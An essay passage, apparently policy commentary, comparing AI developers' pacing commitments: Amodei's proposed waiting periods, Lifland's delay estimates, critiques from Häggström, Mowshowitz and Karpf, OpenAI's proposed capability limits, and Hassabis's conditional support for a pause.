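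They are closer on another measure. Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own as an experiment. Lifland estimates how each waiting period would affect two milestones if companies applied it consistently.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
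|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Lifland calls the shorter period non-negligible and useful practice, but wants a longer one.

The mathematician Olle Häggström is much less impressed. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

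The waiting period is nonetheless better worded than most of the promises discussed here, because Anthropic has said what it won't do, for how long, and after which event. Somebody must still decide when a model "advances the frontier". Amodei thinks 60 to 90 days would be right for everyone, but his company will accept between about a sixth and a quarter of that while its competitors accept no waiting period. If competition explains the difference, Anthropic could say that it will adopt the longer period once named competitors do, which outsiders could check.

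In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's strategy of racing to superintelligence in order to lead a race to the top on safety, which he argues leads others to join both races. He thinks this is not worthwhile because even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, and a company could have much of the same influence from second place. He also says Amodei asserts, without argument, that good practice will make the risks very small. But he agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow China down, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

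That agreement affects what an advance statement should include. If an American company can take reasonable precautions without losing to China, then competition with China isn't a reason to skip them. A company that cites China as a reason to avoid a particular delay should explain why a delay of that length would let China win.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. Amodei concedes much of this. In the passages Lifland quotes, he wants the government to be able to block both a model's release and its training inside a company, through a defined process that avoids arbitrary decisions. But he hasn't given an outside body the same power over Anthropic in the meantime, so Anthropic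 decides whether its own conditions are met.

### Pauses that depend on everybody

On the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reports that they want laboratories to raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Like Amodei's promise to stop, this puts avoiding a danger above reaching a goal. It leaves open what OpenAI would do if it saw control slipping while a competitor refused to accept the limits, which is when developers usually use a rival as an excuse to continue.

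The proposal suggests something to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favours perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures a few days later and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Limiting it would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable in ways that perplexity doesn't capture, so a company could stay within the limit and still become just as dangerous.

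In September 2025, hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind's London office asked for a simpler commitment. They wanted the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to state publicly that it would stop developing frontier models if the other leading developers agreed to stop too. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought he would.

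An answer like that commits Hassabis to little, because the condition is so unlikely to be met. One country that refuses, or one unknown company, is enough to keep everyone building. The answer is still useful if the developers are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers a joint pause to building alone, because it gives the others some reason to think that Hassabis isn't determined to build regardless of what they do. But a remark in an interview is weaker than what the strikers asked for, because it doesn't bind Google and Hassabis could change his mind without telling anyone.

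If every leader gives the same answer, each can go on waiting for the others. They could avoid this by signing an agreement that takes effect only when every company on a named list has signed. The first to sign would risk nothing, and everyone could see who had not signed. The list would have to be short enough to complete, perhaps the five or six developers with the most capable models. The agreement would also have to specify how the signatories would check one another and what would release them if a developer outside the list caught up.
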